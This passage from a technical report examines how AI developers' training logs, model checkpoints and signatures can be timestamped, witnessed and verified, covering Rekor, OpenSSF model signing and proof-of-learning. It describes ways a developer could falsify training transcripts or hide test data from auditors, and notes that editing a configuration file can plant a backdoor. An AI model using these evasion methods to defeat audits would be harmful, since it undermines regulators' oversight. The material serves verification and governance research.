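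Witnesses also help date a log's entries. According to pkg.go.dev, a countersignature in the common format includes the time the witness signed. Every entry under the signed head must have existed by then, so outside witnesses establish a latest possible date for each entry without relying on the log operator's clock.

### When nobody reads the log

Witnesses check only that existing entries have not been altered, so they would countersign a log full of invented training records. *Monitors* read the entries and look for any that should not be there. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of a thief who takes over a software maintainer's identity and signs a malicious release. The log records this release just as it would a genuine one, so the maintainer learns of it only by watching the log for signatures that he or she did not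 make. Trail of Bits improved rekor-monitor, a free program that does this automatically.

If nobody monitors a log, a false entry can stay in it for years with valid proofs. A developer could also log hashes of four different thresholds and later reveal only one, unnoticed. A monitor who counted the entries could ask to see the other three, if the developer had logged all four under the same identity.

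Even someone who wants to monitor a log may be unable to keep up with it. NVIDIA's AICR software project tried to watch Rekor, the public log of the software signing service Sigstore, for signatures made in the project's name. The older version of Rekor could not be searched by the kind of identity the project used, so the project had to read every entry from every user. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the log grew about 50 times faster than the project could read it. In the newer version, a monitor can download entries in bundles of 256, and a single worker process keeps up.

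The final check, that a proof belongs to the file in question, can also fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (January 2026) described a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and checking files. Under certain conditions, Cosign accepted a genuine log entry for a different file. The log was sound, but an attacker could have attached somebody else's proof to a file that nobody had logged.

### Rekor: a fixed order without a trustworthy clock

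Sigstore's log, Rekor, fixes the order of its entries but leaves their times open to change. The times matter because Sigstore's signing certificates last only ten minutes, and someone who checks a signature a year later has to know that the signer made it within that period.

In version 1, the time could come from Rekor. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that this time comes from the log's internal clock, which outsiders cannot verify, and is not part of the data in the append-only tree. The operator could therefore change an entry's time from 12 March to 1 March without changing the root or invalidating any inclusion or consistency proof. Rekor signs the time in its reply to the user, so a user who kept the original reply could show the contradiction, but the log would contain no trace of the change.

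A verifier can date entries in such a log without trusting its clock. Buldas and colleagues proposed that the verifier stamp fresh random numbers of its own and compare other people's stamps with these. A regulator could add a random number to the log every Monday and note its position. An entry between two consecutive numbers entered the log during that week, whatever time the operator displays. However, the regulator has to start before the dispute arises, and the method gives the time of logging, which may be long after somebody wrote the record.

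As a simpler remedy, Sigstore added support for timestamp authorities that follow RFC 3161, the standard described earlier. Version 2 of its log, Rekor, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced in October 2025, no longer returns signed times, so the signer gets an entry from the log and a token from a separate authority. Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature, because a token for the file alone would not show when somebody signed it. NVIDIA's project will not sign with version 2 if no timestamp authority is available, because nobody could verify the result.

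Sigstore's published settings list the same operator, sigstore.dev, for both its public log and its public timestamp authority. Someone who wants independent parties to run the two has to choose another authority, such as DigiCert or FreeTSA.

Sigstore originally planned to move all users to version 2 of Rekor automatically. In mid-2026 it decided to keep version 1 as the public service's default "for the foreseeable future", because version 2 requires changes in users' software and a coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will require more. Version 2 runs in production for those who choose it. Cosign uses a timestamp authority by default where appropriate, but anyone who relies on a Rekor date should check whether it comes with a separate timestamp token or rests on the log's own clock.

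It is less clear whether any witness countersigns Sigstore's public log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, which announced the test version in April 2025, listed built-in witnessing as still to come, and in October Sigstore promised it "soon". Sigstore's *Releases* reports that a 10 November release enabled support for witnessing in the software, but it does not name any witness for the public log. An earlier network, OmniWitness, did include Sigstore among the logs it followed, according to transparency.dev.

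Witnesses were also still scarce in 2026. In April, according to transparency.dev, Google's team offered witnesses for development and staging, the last step before full operation, but was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness that the company provides as a courtesy. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs". An AI developer could use these witnesses to try out a witnessed log, but it would be unwise to base a legal claim on them.

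### Who should run the log?

An AI developer has three main options. It can keep the log private, run its own log but have outsiders witness the heads, or write its entries to a public log.

| | Developer alone | Developer-run, witnessed outside | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors learn | Nothing | The size and growth of the log, if they can see the heads | A hash, a signer and the approximate time of every entry |
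| What it prevents | Edits by staff or intruders who cannot rewrite the whole log | Rewriting any entry under a countersigned head; split views, if enough witnesses are independent | Rewriting by the developer; rewriting by the log's operator, if others witness or copy the log |
| What the developer can still do | Rewrite everything | Log false or contradictory entries that no outsider reads | Log false entries, though outsiders can count them |

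A log that the developer keeps alone is useful against intruders and careless staff, but it gives outsiders almost no assurance. Witnessing changes this while revealing little, because a witness needs only the log's heads and consistency proofs. The regulator may see no entries until an investigation, when it can demand the full log and check that its root matches the one that witnesses countersigned at the time.

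Public logs don't have to contain the records themselves. Sigsum, a deliberately minimal log, stores only 128 bytes per entry: a checksum of the data, a hash of the signer's public key, and a signature. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, describes a threat model in which the attacker controls the signer's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. Even then, the design is meant to expose misuse of the key, because users reject any file without a proof that it is in the log.

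Even so, the pattern of entries reveals a lot. A company that logged every checkpoint would show its rivals when a training run began, how often it crashed and when it ended. Such patterns are easy to study, because in August 2025 Sigstore published a copy of all Rekor's entries as a searchable database (Sigstore, 2026). Oversight Protocol's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2* describes a small file-sealing project that ran into this problem when it moved from its own log to the public one. Its entries would have contained the recipients' public keys, so anyone watching the log could have listed the recipients. The project now logs a hash of each key instead.

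A developer could hide more by logging one Merkle root a day for all its records, but this would lose some of the benefit because outsiders could no longer count the entries. The witnessed private log seems the better compromise for training logs and unreleased checkpoints. A public log suits material the developer will publish anyway, such as system cards and signatures on released models.

### Prototypes for training runs and AI agents

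Researchers have recently built these methods into software that records machine-learning work as it happens. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, which tracks individual training examples. It records when each example was loaded, whether it was used for training or testing, and when it was used in training. At selected checkpoints, it also estimates how much each example influenced the model's answers. FG-Trac combines the entries into a Merkle tree and writes the root to a blockchain.

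FG-Trac slowed training much more for some models than for others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, one pass through the data took 9.47 seconds with FG-Trac and 9.31 without it, an increase of under 2%. In two tests of a more complex model, which predicts autism or attention deficit disorder from brain scans, each pass took 2.48 and 2.93 times as long, though the increase was less than a second in both. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to logging every batch and storing the data for the influence estimates. The models' accuracy barely changed.

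The records for CIFAR-10 filled 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, or about 200 bytes per image per pass. That is more than six times the size of the uncompressed images. At the same rate, a single pass through a billion documents would produce 200 gigabytes of records, which a large developer could easily store. The influence estimates would be harder, since the computation they need grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of weights. A developer that only wanted to establish the order of events could leave them out.

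The roots that Chen and colleagues recalculated matched those on the blockchain in every run. This shows that nobody had changed the records after the software committed them, but not whether anyone had changed them before. Chen and colleagues describe the commitments as periodic, but their step-by-step procedure commits the records after the training loop has finished, which would let an operator rewrite the records of the whole run first. They also acknowledge that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass or suppress the logging.

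*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It describes a system that gathers an agent's calls to models and tools into one package per run. The system signs the package, has a timestamp authority date it, and enters it in a Merkle log. Outside witnesses countersign the log's heads. In tests, the checking software rejected packages with an altered field, a missing seal or a changed timestamp.

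The packages averaged 76 kilobytes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared 100 runs with and without recording, across ten scenarios, and found a median slowdown of −1.8% and a mean of +3.2%. The model ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and its speed varied too much between runs to isolate the effect of recording, so the negative median does not mean that recording makes agents faster. The true slowdown remains unknown because the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends from −10.5% to +16.9%.

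Both systems are prototypes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels NovaFabric experimental, and no independent party has yet tried to verify one of its packages. Its guarantees also depend on several trusted parties, including whoever holds the signing key, who can sign a false package that no later check will detect. When its local storage is full, the system drops events rather than delay the agent.

The tests also showed that a tamper-evident record can be unintentionally incomplete. In an early build, a programming error left network calls, file events and human approvals out of every package without producing an error message. After repairs, the packages contained on average 65% of the kinds of event that the scenarios called for, and most of the missing kinds were ones that NovaFabric cannot yet capture. In a separate trial, a server whose database had no tables confirmed 41,774 uploads but wrote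 none to its index.

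## How is a model checkpoint identified, signed and linked to its origins?

Timestamps and logs date a hash, which is enough for a single short file such as the risk threshold. A checkpoint is harder to identify because the same weights can be stored in many files, each with its own hash.

### When are two checkpoints the same model?

Developers usually split the weights of a large model into many files, called *shards*, and keep them in a folder with several smaller files that the model needs. Model hubs, websites where developers publish models for download, often offer the same weights in more than one format. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) measured the folder for Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, at 2,276 GB. The model's 405 billion weights take up 810 GB at two bytes each, so the folder presumably held nearly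 three copies.

| What somebody does to the checkpoint | Do the weights change? | Do the hashes of the weight files change? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it to another disk | No | No |
| Splits it into different shards or converts the file format | No | Yes |
| Stores each 16-bit number in 32 bits | No | Yes |
| Quantises it (rounds each weight to, say, 8 or 4 bits to save memory) | Yes, slightly | Yes |
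| Trains it further | Yes | Yes |

Equal hashes show that two files are identical, but unequal hashes don't show that two models differ.

A developer could avoid part of this problem by hashing the numbers themselves in a fixed order. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation of a free signing library, mentions tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) as a possible unit to hash, but the library supports only files and parts of files. A hash of the numbers would still not match after quantisation, which seems right because rounding the weights can change the model's answers.

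The practical solution is to sign each converted copy separately and keep the conversion program. Anyone with the original can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise calls for a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes, quantises or otherwise alters a model.

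The weights alone also don't determine what a model does. A full identification has to cover several other things:

- *The configuration*, which sets the number of layers and how they connect. Meiklejohn and colleagues point to research on backdoors that an attacker can plant by editing this file and leaving the weights alone.
- *The tokeniser*, which turns text into the numbers that the model reads. With a different tokeniser, the same sentence reaches the model as different numbers.
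- *The optimiser state*, if anyone is to resume training from the checkpoint. The position in the data and the state of the random number generator belong with it.

A saved model can remain byte-for-byte identical while the software that loads it changes (Dhekne, 2026, *Modelstamp*). Modelstamp, a small Python library, therefore records the installed versions of relevant packages with the model's hash, and compares both before loading the model. A changed version gives an investigator something to check, but doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

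### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing all of a model's files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as suitable for any file format and any size of model. The signing software works as follows:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder. It can cut large files into chunks so that many processors work at once.
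2. It lists each file's path next to its hash. This list is the *manifest*.
3. It puts the manifest into a *statement*, a standard form that also identifies the type of claim. The form comes from in-toto, a framework for signed records of the steps in making software.
4. It signs the statement and places both statement and signature in an *envelope*.
5. It saves the envelope beside the model as a separate file, with the certificate or other details that a reader needs to check the signature.
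6. If the signer uses Sigstore, the software also enters the signature in Rekor, the public log described earlier.

To check a model, the software verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest.

A single signature over the manifest protects against mixing files from different checkpoints. If each file were signed separately, somebody could combine checkpoint A's weights with checkpoint B's tokeniser, and every signature would still be valid. The software can also reduce the manifest to one root hash, which the Coalition for Secure AI suggests using to refer to the model in other documents. A developer could print this hash in a test record or a system card so that readers know which files the document refers to.

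The signer can leave files out of the signature. Sigstore's documentation gives an example that skips the README file, which is harmless, but the same option could leave the configuration unprotected. Anyone relying on a signature should therefore check that the listed files match and that no files are missing from the manifest.

The format also lets a developer sign with Sigstore, a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. Only Sigstore signing produces a log entry automatically, so a developer using another method needs a separate timestamp to date the signature. A self-signed certificate doesn't establish the signer's identity, since anyone can create one in any name.

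The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model when it is trained and again at publication. If it were signed only at publication, a malicious insider could alter it after training, and the signature would cover the altered files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a setup in which the training software obtains a short-lived certificate and signs the model as part of the run.

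### Who signs models today?

The clearest example is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its own hub, the NGC Catalog, in the OpenSSF format since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature protects the model on the way to the user but doesn't rule out earlier tampering.

It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's hub, signs every upload. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that OpenSSF and its partners integrated the format into both NGC and Kaggle, but it describes the Kaggle work as a prototype and an experiment.

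Hugging Face instead lets publishers sign each change with their own key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of its models used this method. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python software, removed a similar option after few publishers used it and nobody could verify many of the signatures. Automatic signing during upload, as in the Kaggle experiment, is meant to avoid these problems by requiring no extra work from publishers.

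All these signatures are on published models. It is unclear whether any frontier developer signs the checkpoints it keeps in-house. Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF reports that one does, but a developer could do so without leaving any public trace. Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a technology preview of the signing tool, supports both private keys and private installations of Sigstore. PyPI (2026) dates the latest listed version of *rh-model-signing* to 27 April.

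### What does hashing cost?

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. The table applies measured speeds to a checkpoint of that size.

| Task | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing in one stream (Dhekne) | about 310 MiB per second | 1.7 hours |
| Hashing in parallel chunks on one server (Meiklejohn and colleagues) | 1.25 GB per second | 27 minutes |
| Hashing on twenty such servers, each with its own shards | 25 GB per second | 80 seconds |
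| Saving the file on the single server | 0.24 GB per second | 2.3 hours |

Dhekne's largest file was 1 GiB, so the first row is an extrapolation. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a terabyte in 800 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The Llama folder mentioned above took 1,941 seconds, which is nearly the same number of bytes per second. The row for twenty servers is simple multiplication and assumes each server reads from its own disk.

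Disks were the main bottleneck in these tests. The 30 GB folder of a smaller Llama model took about one second because it fitted in the server's memory. A developer could therefore save time by hashing each shard before it leaves memory. Signing adds little time by comparison, about half a second per model.

In the one-terabyte test, hashing added 19% to the time needed to save the file. Training could probably continue while another machine hashed the saved copy, which would cut the delay to the run to nearly zero.

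Storing every checkpoint is much more expensive. A 90-day training run with a checkpoint saved every three hours would produce 720 checkpoints, with 1,440 TB of weights in total. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two further numbers for every weight. At four bytes each, these add 8 TB per checkpoint and bring the total to 7,200 TB. The hashes for the whole run, with one for every gigabyte of weights, would take up only 46 MB, and one server could calculate them in about 13 days of processing time. A developer can therefore easily hash every checkpoint, but it has good reason to delete most of them.

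### Lineage records

A manifest identifies a checkpoint without revealing where it came from. A *lineage record* links the checkpoint to its parent, its data and the code that produced it. For checkpoint B in the invented example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Root hash of checkpoint B |
| Parent | Root hash of checkpoint A, and the hash of A's own lineage record |
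| Data | Hash of the dataset for the further training |
| Code and settings | Hashes of the training program and its configuration |
| Signature | Made with the key of the developer's training system |

B's record contains the hash of A's record, so a reader can follow the chain from the released model back to the start of training. The reader would also have seen from the record that the developer trained the model further between the test and the release.

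The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a provenance claim, of the form "identity A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I". The current OpenSSF format doesn't hold such claims. It has an optional section for extra information, but this isn't supported yet, so developers have to record lineage in separate documents that refer to the model's root hash.

The data field is hard to check because developers treat their training data as highly confidential, and with an ordinary hash, an outsider would need to see the whole dataset to check the claim. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a *zero-knowledge set*, a kind of commitment that lets the developer prove that one item is or isn't in the dataset without revealing the others. The developer could then prove, for example, that none of the break-in tasks was in the data. But the proof covers only the list that the developer committed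 to, which may not be the list it trained on. It would also miss a slightly reworded task, which would count as a different item.

### Atlas and AIBoMGen

A developer could leave things out of lineage records it writes by hand. Researchers have built two prototypes that create the records during training.

Atlas, which Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) designed at Intel, relies on special hardware. The training code runs inside a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to enter. A separate program hashes all the run's inputs and outputs, signs the record with a key that the hardware generates, and stores it in a modified version of Rekor. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which produces the chain described above.

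*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Ghent University that relies on a trusted operator instead. Users submit data, a model and settings, but no code of their own. The platform trains the model with a fixed program, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of all the components, the "AI bill of materials" that gives the platform its name.

| | Atlas | AIBoMGen |
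|---|---|---|
| Main trusted parties | The processor and its maker, the operator of the log, those who check the records | The operator of the platform, who also holds its only signing key |
| Can it detect a dishonest cloud provider? | Yes, that is a main purpose | No, if the provider runs the platform |
| Links between successive records | Yes | Planned |
| What users can run | Existing training pipelines, after integration | Approved TensorFlow programs for classification and regression |
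| Measured cost | Under 8% of extra training time | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per run |
| Test cases | Fine-tuning of two language models, on a small scale | Small models on one computer |

The two overhead figures are hard to compare. Atlas monitors the run continuously, and Spoczynski and colleagues call their measurements of it preliminary. AIBoMGen writes its record after training ends, so its overhead was the same whether training took 13 seconds or 231. It would be much larger for a frontier model, because hashing a 2 TB checkpoint alone takes far longer than producing the whole record did in these tests.

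Both systems are far from usable for frontier training. Atlas protects the main processor, but support for attesting the graphics chips that do most of the computation was incomplete, and Atlas left coordination among many machines to future work. That is a serious gap, since a large training run uses thousands of chips. AIBoMGen does not allow custom training code, a restriction few AI laboratories would accept.

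The trusted parties matter more than the overhead. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware. That may be reasonable when a developer rents machines from a cloud company, but less so when it trains in its own data centre and can open the servers. A developer that ran AIBoMGen itself would be signing its own account. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. This would give outsiders more reason to trust the signature, but the developer would have to hand over its model and data.

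### A genuine signature on a false history

A signature on a lineage record shows who vouched for the checkpoint's bytes and history, but not that the history is true. For example, the developer could sign a record for checkpoint A that lists dataset 7 but omits dataset 8, which contained 30 of the test tasks. The signature would be valid, the hash of A would be correct and dataset 7 would be real, but nothing in the record would reveal the omission.

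Automatic recording makes such a lie harder to tell, but still possible. Atlas and AIBoMGen both hash the data entering the run, so a developer could not quietly drop dataset 8 from the record if the system worked as intended. But the developer could still mix the 30 tasks into dataset 7 beforehand and describe the result as ordinary web text. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their platform does not check data for quality or intent.

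The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signers may make false claims. In its scheme, users decide whose claims to believe, and trust a signer less after somebody exposes a false claim. A signature helps because the developer can't easily deny having made the claim. But an outsider needs evidence beyond the record, such as a repeat of part of the training, to discover that the claim is false.

### Which checkpoints are worth keeping?

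Deleting a checkpoint removes most of the value of its timestamp. The hash still proves that some file existed by a certain date, but nobody can show which file it was, or even that it was a model. If the developer had deleted checkpoint A after the test, a regulator could not repeat the 100 tasks to check whether A completed 18. Training A again would not necessarily help, because a tiny difference in rounding produces a different hash.

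Since nobody is likely to keep all 720 checkpoints from the run above, the developer should give priority to those that somebody may later want to examine:

- Every released model, in the exact form that users received, including quantised copies.
- Every checkpoint that a test record or safety document cites. In the example, this means A.
- The checkpoints just before and after an important change. One from each side of 17 February would let an investigator see whether the break-in score jumped when staff added dataset 8.

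With these rules alone, the developer still decides which changes were important. It could also keep a random sample of checkpoints. It would send the hash of each checkpoint to a regulator when it saves the checkpoint, and keep all 56 from each week until the week ends. A public random value, such as those published by NIST's beacon, would then select three to keep, and the developer could delete the rest. Over 90 days this would preserve about 39 checkpoints, or 78 TB of weights. A single false hash would have only about a 5% chance of being selected, so the method would be much more likely to catch a developer that falsified many checkpoints than one that falsified a few.

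For most of these checkpoints, the weights, configuration and tokeniser are enough, because an investigator only needs to run the model. Adding the optimiser state makes the checkpoint five times larger in the example above, and it is worth keeping only if somebody may need to resume training to check the log.

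## Can a training log be checked against the weights it claims to explain?

The signed record that lists dataset 7 and omits dataset 8 would pass every check described so far. A timestamp would show only that the false record existed by a certain date. It is harder to produce checkpoints that match a false log, because training computes each checkpoint from the one before it, the data and the settings. An outsider who has all three can repeat part of the computation and see whether it produces the weights in the log.

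Checking a training log against the weights requires a *training transcript*, the record of a training run: the data and their order, the settings, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Researchers call the party that makes a claim about a computation the *prover* and the party that checks it the *verifier*. Here the prover is the developer, and the verifier might be a regulator or an auditor.

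### Proof-of-learning

Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of data, works out how to change every weight so that the model's error on that batch falls, and moves the weights a little in that direction. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ)

Here Wₜ stands for all the weights at step *t*, Bₜ for the batch, L for the *loss*, or error, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Anyone who has the weights, the batch and the learning rate can therefore calculate the next weights.

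Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a protocol on this. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to check the work of machines that train part of a model for somebody else. It works as follows:

1. During training, the prover saves the weights every *k* steps. For every step it also records the settings, which data went in and a hash of those data.
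2. The prover encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it, and has it timestamped or publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They should look random under a statistical test, or come from an earlier model that has its own proof.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the few segments in which the weights changed most. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeats the *k* steps.
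5. The verifier accepts a segment if its own result lies within a set distance, δ, of the checkpoint in the log.

Without the third step, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the statistical test detected that weights were no longer random after seven training steps on average for one network and after a single step for another, when both networks were still barely better than guessing.

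The developer can keep its data secret until the verifier asks for it, because the hashes prevent the developer from substituting other data later. But repeated checks can reveal much of the data. If training makes 200 passes over the data, with 390 steps in each, and the verifier repeats five single steps from each pass, it will see about 92% of the data. It would see a far smaller share for a language model trained on most of its text only once.

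### Why the weights never match exactly

The distance δ is necessary because even an honest repeat of the training gives slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel and may not use the same order twice. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences build up.

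Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier repeatedly with the same starting weights, data order and settings, and measured the error between runs. They compared this error with the distance between two independently trained networks.

| What they repeated | Distance from the original, as a share of the distance between independent networks |
|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.1% |
| The whole run | 95.5% |
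| The whole run, with the software's reproducible settings | 56.9% |

Repeating the whole run therefore produced a network almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. The reproducible settings slowed training, reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help at all with a larger network. So the verifier has to restart from saved checkpoints, often enough to keep noise well below the differences it is looking for. In these tests, one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough.

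### Which assumptions failed

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang and colleagues soon disputed this with forgeries that took less. Fang and all seven inventors of the method, including Jia, responded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They could not get one of Zhang's attacks to work, and found that another worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the checkpoints were, which is the verifier's decision. But they also showed that the original protocol was weaker than either side had thought.

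One faulty assumption was that a single distance limit δ suits every step. Noise varies during honest training, so a limit loose enough to accept every honest segment is too loose for some of them. If the logged weights hardly change over a segment, the weights from repeating it will also be close to the starting point, and therefore close to the logged weights, whatever the data were. Forged logs of this kind passed even when the verifier repeated every segment. Fang and colleagues found that a limit proportional to the size of the change stopped all the attacks known at the time, but could not prove it was the best possible limit.

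The protocol also treated the largest changes as representative of the whole run. A forger who knows this rule can do the real training for the segments the verifier will pick and invent the rest. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a verifier that checked the five largest changes in each pass missed the invented segments every time. Choosing segments at random prevents the forger from controlling which ones are checked, but it can still miss false segments.

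Fang and colleagues left open whether someone who has only the finished weights could produce a fully valid log with less computation than training took, and they traced the question to unsolved problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. Repeating the training doesn't produce such a log, because it leads to different weights. Independent runs of the same small network ended about 71 units apart, when the weights themselves had a length of only 55.

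*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes *forgeability*, the possibility of replacing some of the logged training data with other data that produce almost the same changes in the weights. A developer could use such a swap to claim that a model was never trained on a given document. Comparing the weights will reveal the swap if the remaining difference is larger than hardware noise and the allowed difference is set tightly enough, but no comparison of weights can reveal it if the remaining difference is smaller than the noise.

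*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the scalability and robustness of proof-of-learning as unsolved problems. *PoLO* (2025) found that newer schemes for proving ownership, which also log and replay training, had the same weaknesses as proof-of-learning in privacy, efficiency and resistance to forgery.

### When the prover knows the true run

Proof-of-learning was designed to stop a thief who has the finished model but not its training history. A developer lying about its own model is in a stronger position because it has the genuine checkpoints and data, and may need to falsify only a small part of the log. It may also be willing to pay for a forgery that costs twice as much as the training run if omitting dataset 8 from the log saves a valuable product.

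*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore defined a harder problem, *proof of training transcript*, in which the verifier must accept the true transcript and reject any other whose data or settings differ substantially. A good protocol takes little computation to run and a very large amount to deceive, even for someone who starts from the true transcript. Shavit did not have such a protocol and left finding a provably secure and efficient one to future work.

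He did suggest some ways to make forgery harder. The verifier could require every run to start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short seed. This would prevent a developer from disguising one long run as several short ones by presenting the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it doesn't yet know which weights a false log would have to explain. And the verifier could keep some of its tests secret, much as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger can't be sure of passing them all.

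Developers would be reluctant to hand over their data and weights, so Shavit proposes using a group of computers that the developer and the verifier both trust and that have no connection to the outside. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later, the developer loads the files themselves onto these computers, which check them against the hashes and run the tests.

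### The protocol of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned some of these ideas into a protocol. Before training, the developer computes a seed from its whole dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins values end to end. The developer chooses *r*, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public generator then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data.

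If the developer in the invented example had trained checkpoint A in this way on datasets 7 and 8 together, and later removed dataset 8 from the transcript, the remaining items would give a different seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different data order. The genuine checkpoints would match neither. The seed also makes it hard to design data that push the weights in a chosen direction, because the developer would need to know what the weights will be when the model trains on each item, and it doesn't know the order until it has fixed the whole dataset.

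This also shows the order of events without a clock. If the starting weights come from the seed, the dataset must have been complete before the first training step.

The developer might still look for another dataset and seed that lead to the same final model. Choi and colleagues argued informally that this search would probably fail. Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, so training can end at an enormous number of equally good sets of weights, and a new random start is unlikely to lead to the same one. The argument assumes that these sets of weights lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues did not prove.

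The verifier receives the transcript and goes through these checks:

1. *Final weights.* The last checkpoint must be the model in question.
2. *Seed.* The verifier hashes the dataset and derives the seed, the data order and a set of held-out data that the developer must not have used for training.
3. *Starting weights.* These must match the ones the seed produces. If they do not, the verifier rejects the transcript.
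4. *Data order.* Each checkpoint should show fresh traces of the data the model had supposedly just read.
5. *Missing data.* The same traces give an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped.
6. *Held-out loss.* The model's error on the held-out data should change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next.
7. *Size of the change.* The weights should move about as far in each segment as in neighbouring ones.
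8. *Repeated training.* The verifier repeats every segment that looked suspicious, plus some random ones, and compares the results with the logged checkpoints.

The fourth and fifth checks rely on the fact that a language model, just after training on a text, predicts it a little better than similar texts it has not seen. This advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this *memorisation* as the average loss on held-out data minus the loss on the text itself. The difference should jump in the segment where the text was used.

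To test the order, the verifier samples texts from a segment and counts how many show a larger jump than the median text in the whole dataset. If the stated order is false, about half of them should. With 100 texts, 70 or more would do so by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

To test for missing data, the verifier finds the level below which 10% of held-out texts fall. Texts that the model never read should fall below it just as often. If only 1% of the segment's texts fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about a tenth of the segment, because skipping more would have put more than 1% below that level.

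### What the experiments caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved 18 checkpoints. They then falsified the training transcripts in several ways.

| False claim | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two different runs presented as one | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data |
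| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The expected memorisation was missing, even in a 1% sample of the data |
| Undeclared data added to one segment (50% more of the same kind, or 5% of computer code) | The weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment gave a different result; the memorisation test saw nothing |
| Listed data skipped (5%, 50% or 95% of a segment) | The upper limit on missing data was higher than for honest segments |

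The memorisation effect also appeared in three published Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, and was clearer in the larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. This is a drawback because the last segments shape the model that users receive.

The new tests would use about 1.3% as much computing as training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Repeating parts of the training would take additional computing, depending on how many segments the verifier selects. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce those parts, which may be difficult to obtain if the developer uses its own specialised chips.

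For the invented example, the protocol's most important gap is that it misses small additions. If the developer declared dataset 8, the regulator could search it and find the 30 break-in tasks. If the developer hid the tasks among billions of other texts, they would change the weights too little for the checks to detect. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights and modest amounts of extra data confined to a few segments. A developer might disguise larger additions by using a lower learning rate than it reports, or by combining several of the falsifications above. Choi and colleagues had not tested whether this would work.

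### Models that produce their own training data

In reinforcement learning, the developer cannot commit to its training data in advance. Suppose the developer made checkpoint B by letting checkpoint A attempt thousands of computer tasks, scoring the attempts and training the model to repeat the successful ones. The attempts are the training data, and most of them come from versions of the model that do not exist when training starts. The developer therefore has no complete dataset to hash before training, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol.

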